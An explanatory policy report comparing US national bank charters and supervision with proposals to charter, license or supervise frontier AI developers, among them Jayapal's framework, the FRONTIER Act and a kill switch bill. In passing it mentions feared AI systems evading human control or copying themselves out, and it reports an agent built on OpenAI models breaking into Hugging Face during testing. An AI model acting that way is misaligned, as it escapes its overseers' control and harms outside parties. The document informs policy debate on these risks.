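# National bank charters and supervision as a model for licensing AGI developers

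## What a national bank charter is, and the argument for extending it to AI developers

A national bank charter creates a bank under US federal law and permits it to do business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, has issued these charters since the 1860s under the National Bank Act. A company needs a national or state charter to take deposits from the public. The charter's conditions apply for as long as the bank exists: officials inspect its books, its owners must keep a minimum amount of their own money at risk, and the government can close it.

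In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from Washington State, proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence, in which every AI company would need a charter to do business in the country (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). At the end of November the proposal was still a framework and had not been introduced as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Scholars have argued for bank-style supervision of AI developers since 2023. They all reason by analogy with banking, so this section explains the banking side first.

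### What a bank does, and who pays when it fails

A bank takes deposits, makes loans and processes payments. Most of its assets are loans and securities (tradable debts such as government bonds). It funds them with deposits and other borrowing, which it must repay, and with capital, which belongs to its owners. According to *Introduction to Financial Services* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), a bank's equity equals its assets minus its liabilities and is the core of its capital. Capital is therefore a source of funding, not a store of cash. It matters because it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do.

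A hypothetical bank has $100 million of assets, $90 million of deposits and $10 million of capital. If its borrowers default on $4 million, its capital shrinks to $6 million and the depositors lose nothing. If they default on $15 million, the capital is gone, and someone other than the owners must cover the remaining $5 million.

The owners don't have to pay that bill because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. The rule covers nearly every corporation, but it has more effect in a bank because so much of the money belongs to other people. Suppose the managers of the invented bank can make a bet that is equally likely to add $20 million to its assets or to destroy $30 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but the owners may still want it because they gain $20 million if it succeeds and lose only their $10 million if it fails,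 an average gain of $5 million. If it fails, the depositors, or whoever insures them, bear the other $20 million of the loss.

Lenders to an ordinary company would notice such a bet and ask for higher interest or their money back. Most bank depositors have little reason to notice, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency, insures their deposits up to $250,000 each. The insurance, which banks pay for and the federal government backs, is meant to prevent runs. Depositors can ask for their money on any day, while a bank's loans may take years to be repaid, so no bank can repay everyone at once. If other depositors seem likely to leave, each one does well to withdraw early, even when the bank's loans are sound. Insurance removes the reason to rush, but it also removes the reason to watch the bank. Economists call the resulting temptation to take risks at someone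 else's expense moral hazard.

A bank's failure can also hurt people who had no dealings with it. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, describes three ways this happens. A bank that cannot pay its debts may bring down the banks that lent to it. Investors and depositors may pull their money from other banks that look similar. And a bank that sells assets in a hurry drives down their price, which lowers the value of the same assets on other firms' books. In the spring of 2023, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, led customers to pull their money from similar banks. Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which shared some of its weaknesses, also failed, and the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC took emergency measures over a weekend to limit the contagion. When many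 banks weaken together, even creditworthy households and businesses may be unable to borrow, which deepens a recession. Tarullo points out that banks leave these wider losses out of their calculations of risk and return.

### How a charter differs from other permissions

To form most companies, the founders file papers with a state, which creates a corporation for any lawful purpose without asking whether the business is a good idea. *The Bank Charter and Its Would-Be Modernizers* (Zaring, 2018) describes ordinary incorporation as available essentially on demand. Before granting a national bank charter, however, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines the founders' experience, money and business plan. AI developers are ordinary companies, so no official had to find their founders fit to build AI.

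A licence permits an existing person or company to carry on an activity or release a product. If the state withdraws a restaurant's licence to sell spirits, the restaurant can go on serving food. A national bank's charter, by contrast, both creates the corporation and authorises it to do banking. Andrew Scott (2022), in *An Analysis of Bank Charters and Selected Policy Issues*, calls a bank charter "effectively a business license", which is right for many purposes, since nobody may run a bank without one. But this description leaves out that whoever can revoke a charter can end the whole firm, not just one line of its business.

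Approval of a single product is narrower still. The US Food and Drug Administration approves each drug separately, based on evidence about that drug, and does not grade the company's finances or its board. Bank supervisors monitor the firm that makes the loans rather than approving each loan.

Public argument about AI tends to conflate these permissions. Common Dreams reported in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026) that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, praised Jayapal's framework by saying that the country has long required banks, drug makers and nuclear operators to meet public terms before they do business. That is true, but the terms apply to the firm in banking, to each product in medicine and to each plant in nuclear power. Jayapal's framework combines a charter for the company with federal approval of high-risk systems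 before release. It would also cover companies that already exist, so its "charter" is partly a licence in the strict sense.

### Who oversees American banks

States also charter banks, and the type of charter determines which federal agency oversees a bank. By Scott's count, the country had 4,914 insured banks and savings institutions in September 2021. The OCC had chartered 1,019 of them, about a fifth, and these held roughly 65% of the assets ($15.1 trillion of $23.3 trillion). The number of insured institutions fell from a peak of 18,083 in 1986 to 4,517 in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

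| Body | Banks it oversees | Other main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | National banks and federal savings associations | Grants national charters |
| Federal Reserve, the central bank | State banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System; companies that own banks | Lends to banks that run short of cash |
| FDIC | State banks that have not joined | Insures deposits; takes over failed banks; keeps a backup supervisory role at other insured banks |
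| State agencies | State banks, together with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC | Grant state charters |

A typical national bank deals with all three federal bodies. The OCC charters and examines it. The bank must join the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company if it has one. The bank generally needs FDIC insurance, and if it fails, the FDIC becomes its receiver, taking it over and selling it or winding it up. According to Scott, the FDIC was the primary federal supervisor of 3,171 state banks in 2021, the largest group by number, which contradicts Zaring's claim that the FDIC does no ongoing supervision of the banks it insures. Unlike most agencies, the OCC receives no appropriations from Congress and is funded by fees from the banks it oversees.

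### Regulation and supervision

These agencies both regulate and supervise banks. Regulation means writing rules for a whole class of banks, while supervision means overseeing one bank continuously, with the power to demand information and discretion over how to respond. Michael Hsu (2024), in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of the OCC, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. A bank can follow the rules and still be unsafe, just as a driver can keep to the speed limit and still be a danger in fog.

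Examiners supervise a bank by reading its internal records, questioning its managers, giving it a confidential rating (CAMELS, on a scale of 1 to 5) and telling it what to fix, but they do not run the bank. The legal standard is "safety and soundness", which requires managers to run a bank without risking abnormal loss or failure. As Tarullo notes, Congress has never specified how safe a bank must be, so examiners have always had considerable discretion. Most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding, but banks usually comply, partly because the agencies can order them to stop a practice, impose fines, remove executives or withhold approval of a merger.

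The Federal Reserve argues in *About Bank Supervision* that rules alone are not enough because no set of rules can anticipate every risk. Tarullo adds that an environmental agency can measure and limit a factory's emissions, but nobody can measure a bank's probability of failure in that way, so a rule that banks must run no more than a 1% risk of failing would be impossible to monitor. Regulators instead write rules about things they can observe, above all capital, and a bank may comply while its real risk grows. A balance sheet may show outsiders that a bank holds commercial property loans, but not how carefully it made them. With one possible exception, the three banks that failed in 2023 had apparently complied with capital and other rules for most of the period that official reviews later covered, so much of the blame fell on supervision.

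### Frontier AI developers and the harms people fear

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Training means adjusting a model's internal settings using vast quantities of data, and frontier models need so much computing power that few companies can afford to train them. US federal law has no settled definition of a frontier developer. A bipartisan House discussion draft defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has at least $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a frontier model, according to Justin Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That definition would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Jayapal's framework applies to "AI companies" and, according to Broadband Breakfast, leaves the term undefined. Some of these developers openly aim to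 build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary.

The feared harms include criminals or hostile states using a model to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons, a system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they fail to stop, and employers replacing workers faster than the workers can find other jobs. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Lori Trahan, a co-author of the House draft, on threats to national security, safety and the workforce. Jayapal went further at a hearing in September 2026, saying that leading researchers and even the heads of AI companies believe the technology could lead to human extinction, according to *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI* in News India Times. Her framework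 also targets surveillance and the market power of large technology companies, which are familiar complaints about the industry that do not depend on further AI progress.

### The argument in five premises

The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal argues for acting in advance because AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the event, and because fines neither repair the damage nor truly deter the next offence. That reasoning would support many kinds of rule, including a simple test before each release. The argument for a charter with bank-style supervision is longer. It extends a belief its supporters hold about banks to frontier AI developers, and it has five premises.

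1. The firm can impose losses on outsiders that it will not bear. In banking this follows from limited liability, deposit insurance and contagion. An AI developer's shareholders likewise can lose only what they invested, while a model that helped an attacker to disable a power grid could cost the public more than the company is worth. A developer that counted only its own possible losses would then take more risk than the public would choose.

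2. Officials can judge at entry who is fit. The OCC asks whether a proposed bank's founders are experienced, have enough capital and are likely to obey the law, and it asks before the bank takes its first deposit. An AI chartering agency would put similar questions about a developer's managers, finances, security and safety plans. The premise is a claim about prediction. It holds that what officials can see at the start tells them something about how the company will behave once it is operating.

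3. Officials with inside access find problems in time. A bank's loan files are closed to outsiders, and examiners exist to read them. A developer's unreleased models, internal test results and training plans are similarly out of public view. Access is only part of the claim, because officials must also understand what they see and raise it early enough for the company, or the government, to prevent the harm.

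4. Risk can be measured well enough to trigger requirements. Banking manages this with stand-ins. Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets, after weighting each asset for its riskiness, and as the ratio falls through set levels a US rule called prompt corrective action obliges supervisors to step in. For AI the usual candidate is the capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. The premise does not demand an exact probability of disaster. It demands a measure that rises and falls with the danger and that companies cannot easily game.

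5. The charter is worth having and can credibly be taken away. Banks get valuable things in return for their obligations, among them the exclusive right to fund loans with deposits, federal insurance and access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. The future profit that owners would lose with the charter is its charter value, and it can change their choices. In the earlier example, the bet paid the owners an average of $5 million. If failure would also cost them a charter worth $12 million, they stand to gain $20 million or lose $22 million with equal chances, and the bet loses them $1 million on average. Any charter value above $10 million is enough to put them off. The sum works only if owners expect officials to act. In the OCC's early decades closure was nearly its only legal remedy, and Tarullo records that it sometimes held back even when a bank had broken the law, since closing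 banks could cut off credit that a growing economy needed. An AI charter's value would lie mainly in permission to do business in the United States at all, and Jayapal's office says that companies which break its terms or endanger the public would be shut down.

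## Proposals to charter, license or supervise AI developers

Most proposals for overseeing AI developers borrow one or two parts of financial oversight and leave out the charter, though Jayapal's framework copies it. The earliest proposals were for a licence to build or release powerful models. The leading bipartisan bill of 2026 would license private assessors instead, and the Trump administration has relied mostly on the companies' consent.

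### The licensing proposals of 2023

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would hold companies to safety standards based on tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent auditors would check compliance.

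Two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues proposed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Developers would register with the government and report to it, experts and officials would agree on safety standards, and a public authority would enforce them, possibly by requiring a licence. Under the standards, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the findings to decide on release, and monitor it afterwards.

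In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage their risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit them.

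The proposals were closer to bank supervision than the word "licence" suggests, because these duties would continue after the licence was granted. None would have required owners to keep a minimum amount of their own money at risk or made the company's legal existence depend on the licence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that the falling cost of training would let unlicensed developers catch up, while licensing would concentrate the market among a few companies.

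Congress enacted none of the three proposals. OpenAI has since backed a single set of national rules. Its blueprint of June 2026 would write the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

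### Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework

Jayapal released her framework on 1 October 2026, and by the end of November it still had no legislative text.

An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide whether to charter smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would pay for the Authority, much as bank fees pay for the OCC. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the Authority. Companies would need approval again every ten years.

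Broadband Breakfast lists the resulting duties. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it. The company would also have to recognise its workers' union and bargain with it.

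Under the framework, a developer would need separate federal approval to release a high-risk system, and would first have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government facility. Officials and certified non-profit groups could keep testing the system after release. Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown capability, which federal safety inspectors could order them to use. Jayapal writes in *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) that the law would ban any model that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime.

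Other terms concern the structure of the industry. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, or AI systems, but not both. A chartered company could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also ban overlapping boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals between companies. If a company used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users, the government could order it to separate parts of its business.

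The remaining terms go well beyond safety. Developers would have to get permission and pay to use copyrighted works, trade secrets and personal likenesses. They could not use certain data about people's location, shopping or health, or compel employees to train systems designed to replace them. A "Monopoly Data Tax" and civil penalties would fund payments, called AI Bonds, to Americans. States could pass stricter laws, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal terms.

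The heaviest sanction, for particularly egregious conduct, is loss of the charter, which Common Dreams describes as essentially a corporate death penalty. Jayapal writes that executives could also face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences.

The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal says the constant oversight, safety mandates and separation of businesses come from national bank charters, and the testing before release comes from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Banking does have similar rules, since US law has long limited the mixing of banking with ordinary commerce, and a bank's officers sign a report on its condition every quarter. But accounting rules define the figures those officers vouch for, while an AI executive would swear that a system was safe with no agreed measure of safety. A prosecutor could therefore prove perjury only if the executive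 had hidden or invented something specific.

The terms that Broadband Breakfast reports include no minimum capital, no confidential rating and no receiver to take over a failing company, all of which are part of the banking system. Bank supervisors use capital requirements and ratings to act while a problem is still small. Without them, an AI Authority would need another way to tell a company in mild trouble from one it should close.

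Congress's role departs from modern banking. The OCC decides applications for national charters without a vote in Congress, and its charters don't expire. Having legislators approve each company is closer to how states chartered banks in the early republic. It would also be slow. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says he has yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor. Many AI companies are already worth more than $1 billion, and each would need Congress to act on its application.

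The $1 billion threshold is also a poor guide to danger, because a company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn. A firm that sells transcription software could be worth $2 billion, while a small laboratory with a model that helped people design pathogens might be worth $50 million. The laboratory would still need a charter, but it would take the less demanding route.

The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether either firm counts as one. Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, rents out computing power, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service, trains its own Nova models and runs a huge retail business. A broad reading of the framework's terms would force Amazon to break those businesses apart, but if "AI company" meant only a firm whose main business is AI, Amazon might not need a charter.

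Jayapal's office defends the framework's breadth by arguing that separate bills on privacy, children's safety, labour and competition let lobbyists divide the people who have been harmed and stall the bills one at a time. The drawback is that the same sanction has to cover very different offences. A government might close a company that knowingly released a dangerous model, but it would be much less likely to do so over a dispute about union recognition, and executives would know that. The framework therefore needs smaller penalties that officials would use, and its civil penalties and separation orders partly meet that need.

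Dayen (2026) raises another objection in the subtitle of an *Organized Money* podcast episode with Jayapal, asking why the country needs new regulations if it doesn't enforce existing law. Jayapal's office answers that the framework would leave existing laws in force and make breaking them a charter violation too, with mandatory consequences. That would help where prosecutors now lack a strong enough penalty, but less where they lack staff or political backing, since the new Authority could run short of both.

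*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly against prescriptive rules that developers must meet before deploying a system. It discusses an outline that Senator Maria Cantwell published six days after Jayapal's, but the argument applies to both. Cato prefers the usually voluntary standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body, because that agency works with industry and revises its guidance continually. This is a good argument against fixing test methods in a statute, but a weaker one against a charter whose Authority could update its tests. Companies can also decline to follow a voluntary standard.

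The midterm elections of November 2026 slightly improved the framework's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, and President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. If he vetoed a charter bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House if every member voted.

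### A self-regulatory body like the one for stockbrokers

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a lighter arrangement, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from industry. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this regulator as modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a body modeled on FINRA.

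FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbroking firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Members' fees pay for this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Brokers therefore regulate themselves under a government agency, whereas government officials examine banks directly. Dayen nonetheless describes one of the ideas before Congress as a self-regulatory regime similar to banks.

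Membership of FINRA works as a licence. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public as a broker, though the company itself survives. A similar body for AI could attract more expertise than a government department, because developers would fund it and it could pay higher salaries. It could also revise its rules without waiting for Congress.

FINRA's model would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms and can afford to lose one. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, expelling one would remove a fifth of its income, and the other four would be judging a direct competitor. An industry-wide tax or government funding would solve the income problem, but only a governing board independent of the developers would deal with the conflict of interest.

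The July reports describe an idea under consideration and give no terms for membership or penalties. In mid-October it was still one of several proposals under discussion, along with outright bans on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed measure described here. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The bill licenses the organisations that assess developers but does not require developers to hold a licence.

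*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) covers frontier models, which it defines by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

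Duties increase with the developer's size. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. BillTrack50, a bill-summary service, also describes a revenue test. Spending is easier to observe than danger, and a spending test singles out the richest developers, much as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan recommend in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that this approach limits the bill to a handful of companies and spares start-ups.

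A large frontier developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks such as AI helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without human oversight or evading control. It would also have to publish a report before deploying each new or substantially modified model, and an independent auditor would check every year whether it was following its plan.

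An independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, would also assess whether a very large developer's plan was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if followed. If a developer promised to test each model for skill at cyberattacks and hold back any that scored above 80 out of 100, the auditor would check whether it had done so. A developer could pass that audit with an inadequate plan, so the IVO would assess whether, for example, a model scoring 75 could already cripple a hospital.

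In banking, similarly, an accounting firm audits a bank's books and government examiners judge whether the bank is run soundly. The FRONTIER Act would give the examiners' task to private organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this uses the expertise and capacity of the industry's specialists and the competition between them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit group that has promoted independent verification, adds that the technology moves faster than any law, so the statute should set the goal and let competing verifiers improve the methods.

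Competition can also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. A developer that could choose its verifier would have the same reason to choose a lenient one. To guard against this, the bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. PRIA, a site that summarises legislation, reports that the bill also sets conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and has the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, monitor the market's capacity. But revocation would work best after a visible failure, and a verifier of catastrophic risk might approve bad plans for years before one occurred.

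Under the bill, government officials would have little to do with a developer in ordinary times, without the continuing supervision that the legal scholar Peter Wills has argued for. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. According to PRIA, anyone who violated an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison.

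Fathom supports the bill but thinks this power comes too late. It wants the government to be able to press a company to close gaps in its plan well before a catastrophe is imminent. Bank supervisors can tell a bank to fix a weakness years before it threatens the bank's survival. An official whose only choices are to do nothing or suspend a leading company's main product will hesitate, especially when the evidence is disputed.

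The bill's sponsors are divided over its effect on state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* had already called the June draft a giveaway to the industry that blocked responsible state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Politico reported that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

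In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December. At the start of December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Politico suggested she might go ahead without him. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Voluntary review, export controls and the White House Accord

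While Congress debated, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which asked developers to give the government early access to their models. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a 30-day review for models that companies submit voluntarily. The order was a scaled-back version of stricter plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

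The order also required a framework of safety and security standards. In late July, The Information reported that the White House had sent developers a draft for comment, but the public had not seen it by the end of the month. Like a bank examination, the review gives officials access to something private, but a developer can decline to submit its model, whereas a bank cannot refuse to be examined.

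The administration had a stronger tool in export controls, which require a company to get government permission before supplying certain products or technology to foreigners. It applied them to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and lifted them around the start of July. Critics call this de facto licensing, because officials stopped a company from offering its models as it wished even though no AI licensing law existed. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes the controls as a "kill switch" and argues that an executive able to bypass statute with enforcement letters will ignore whatever framework Congress passes. It recommends that Congress limit the use of export controls in the same law that regulates AI.

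The comparison with banking supports Brookings's position. The OCC can close a national bank only on grounds listed in statute. A developer facing an open-ended power can't tell which conduct will trigger it, so the threat does little to make the company safer. It may just encourage the company to stay on good terms with the White House.

A bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would write a shutdown power into law. Their AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting intelligence officials and the Commerce Department, Homeland Security could order an operator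 to slow a system down or switch it off. According to Broadband Breakfast, defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches.

The bill might not have covered the incident that preceded it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. That breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Bank examiners, by contrast, have authority over everything inside the bank. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since chosen as their caucus chair, wants the bill passed before January, but it was still in committee at the end of November.

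The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is looser than any of these. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Large public companies already have all three for their financial accounts, where they work partly because securities law penalises false accounts and a regulator inspects the auditors. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. He promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and days later named Jay Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

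### The proposals side by side

| Measure | Who must hold permission | Who grants it | On what standard | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National bank charter, for comparison | Any company that wants to be a national bank | OCC | Fit founders, enough capital and a sound plan at entry; safety and soundness afterwards | Orders, fines, removal of executives, closure |
| Licensing proposals of 2023 | Developers of the most capable models; for Blumenthal and Hawley, high-risk models too | A new agency or oversight body | Risk management, testing and audits | Loss of the licence |
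| National AI Charter Act framework | Every "AI company", a term it leaves undefined | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new Authority for the rest | The charter's terms, plus a demonstration of safety for each high-risk system | Civil penalties, separation orders, shutdown, loss of the charter, possible criminal charges |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Unsettled | An independent body with industry input | Safety of models; details unsettled | Unsettled; FINRA can fine, suspend or expel |
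| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The assessors; developers need no licence | Commerce Department | For assessors, Commerce's criteria; for very large developers, a plan adequate to reduce catastrophic risk | Assessors can lose their licence; Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, but operators must be able to shut systems down | Not applicable | Reporting of incidents and obedience to emergency orders | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
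| June 2026 executive order | Nobody; developers submit models voluntarily | Not applicable | A 30-day review, with standards in draft in July | No penalty for declining |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since lifted | Anthropic, for two models | The administration | Opaque, according to Brookings | Penalties under export law |
| White House Accord | Nobody; six companies signed | Not applicable | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None in law |

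## Open entry or official approval: free banking and the National Bank Act

Jayapal's framework would have Congress vote on the charter of each large AI company, much as American states once passed a special act to admit each bank. Many states later replaced special acts with a general law that let anyone who met fixed terms open a bank. Today an official judges each application for a bank charter.

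### Special acts of the legislature

Before 1837 the founders of a bank had to convince their state's legislators that the area needed another bank and that they were competent to run it. Each charter had its own terms, which usually covered reserves, capital and the types of loan the bank could make. Rolnick and Weber (1985) call the process "cumbersome and very political" in *Banking Instability and Regulation in the U.S. Free Banking Era* and say it severely limited the number of banks.

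Congress used the same method to create the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, each with a twenty-year charter. Both were partly private businesses and partly public institutions, and they sometimes used their financial power to restrain other banks they thought were issuing too much paper money. Congress declined to renew the First Bank's charter in 1811. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, and it expired four years later. Both banks were solvent, but opponents thought they had become too big and too powerful, a complaint Jayapal also makes about the largest technology companies.

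### Free banking

In the 1830s most American paper money consisted of notes from private banks. A note was a bank's promise to pay its holder a fixed sum in gold or silver on demand, so anyone who accepted one was in effect lending to the bank. Michigan passed the first free banking law in 1837. New York and Georgia followed in 1838, and eighteen states had such laws by 1860. These laws were called "free" because anyone who met their requirements could open a bank without approval from a legislator or an official, though the banks still had rules to follow.

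*Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States* (Dwyer, 1996) describes how free banking worked. A bank's founders raised a minimum amount of capital, bought government bonds and deposited them with a state authority. The authority signed a matching amount of notes and gave them to the bank to lend or spend. The bank kept the interest on the bonds as long as it redeemed its notes in gold or silver. If the bonds' value fell below that of the notes, the bank had to add bonds or withdraw notes. If a bank refused to redeem even one note and did not pay within a short grace period, the authority closed it, sold the bonds and shared the proceeds among the noteholders.

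Suppose a bank had issued $50,000 of notes against $50,000 of bonds. If the bonds lost a fifth of their value and the bank closed, their sale would raise $40,000, or 80 cents for each dollar of notes. Noteholders could sue for the rest, and in many states each shareholder was liable for an extra sum equal to the stock he had agreed to buy. State officials had to value the bonds but did not have to judge whether the founders were honest or able, so the system's safety depended on the quality of the assets that the law accepted.

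Michigan's free banking law accepted poor security for banknotes. A bank's founders could lodge mortgages on land, which appraisers could overvalue, or personal guarantees, which were only as good as the guarantor's finances. Soon after the law passed, banks across the country stopped paying gold and silver for their notes, and Michigan briefly let its new banks do the same. The state had 18 banks in December 1837 and 40 two months later, but only nine by September 1839. At one bank, state commissioners found nine boxes that supposedly held a thousand dollars in coin each. The box the teller opened was full of silver half-dollars, but the other eight had silver on top and lead, nails or broken glass underneath.

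Dwyer estimates that Michigan's noteholders lost between 30% and 60% of the face value of their notes, or about $1.2 million. Others put the losses much lower. A footnote in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (Rolnick and Weber, 1983) cites a January 1839 report in which the state's commissioners were confident that all but two of more than 20 closed banks had enough assets to pay their noteholders. But many of those assets were land, and one commissioner later recalled that the land was worth far less than its appraised value. Dwyer's higher figure rests on a report from later in 1839 that the banks were redeeming notes at about 39 cents on the dollar, which is better evidence than the commissioners' forecast.

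New York did much better. It required banks to back their notes with state bonds or mortgages, and the mortgages seem to have caused less trouble there than in Michigan. At first it valued bonds at face value even when the market price was lower, so a founder could buy bonds for $80,000, issue $100,000 of notes against them, spend the notes for perhaps $90,000 and disappear. The legislature closed this loophole in 1840 by valuing each bond at the lower of its face value and its market price. New York's noteholders lost 4% of the value of all free bank notes in 1842, but less than 0.1% in every year after 1848.

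### How much noteholders lost, and why

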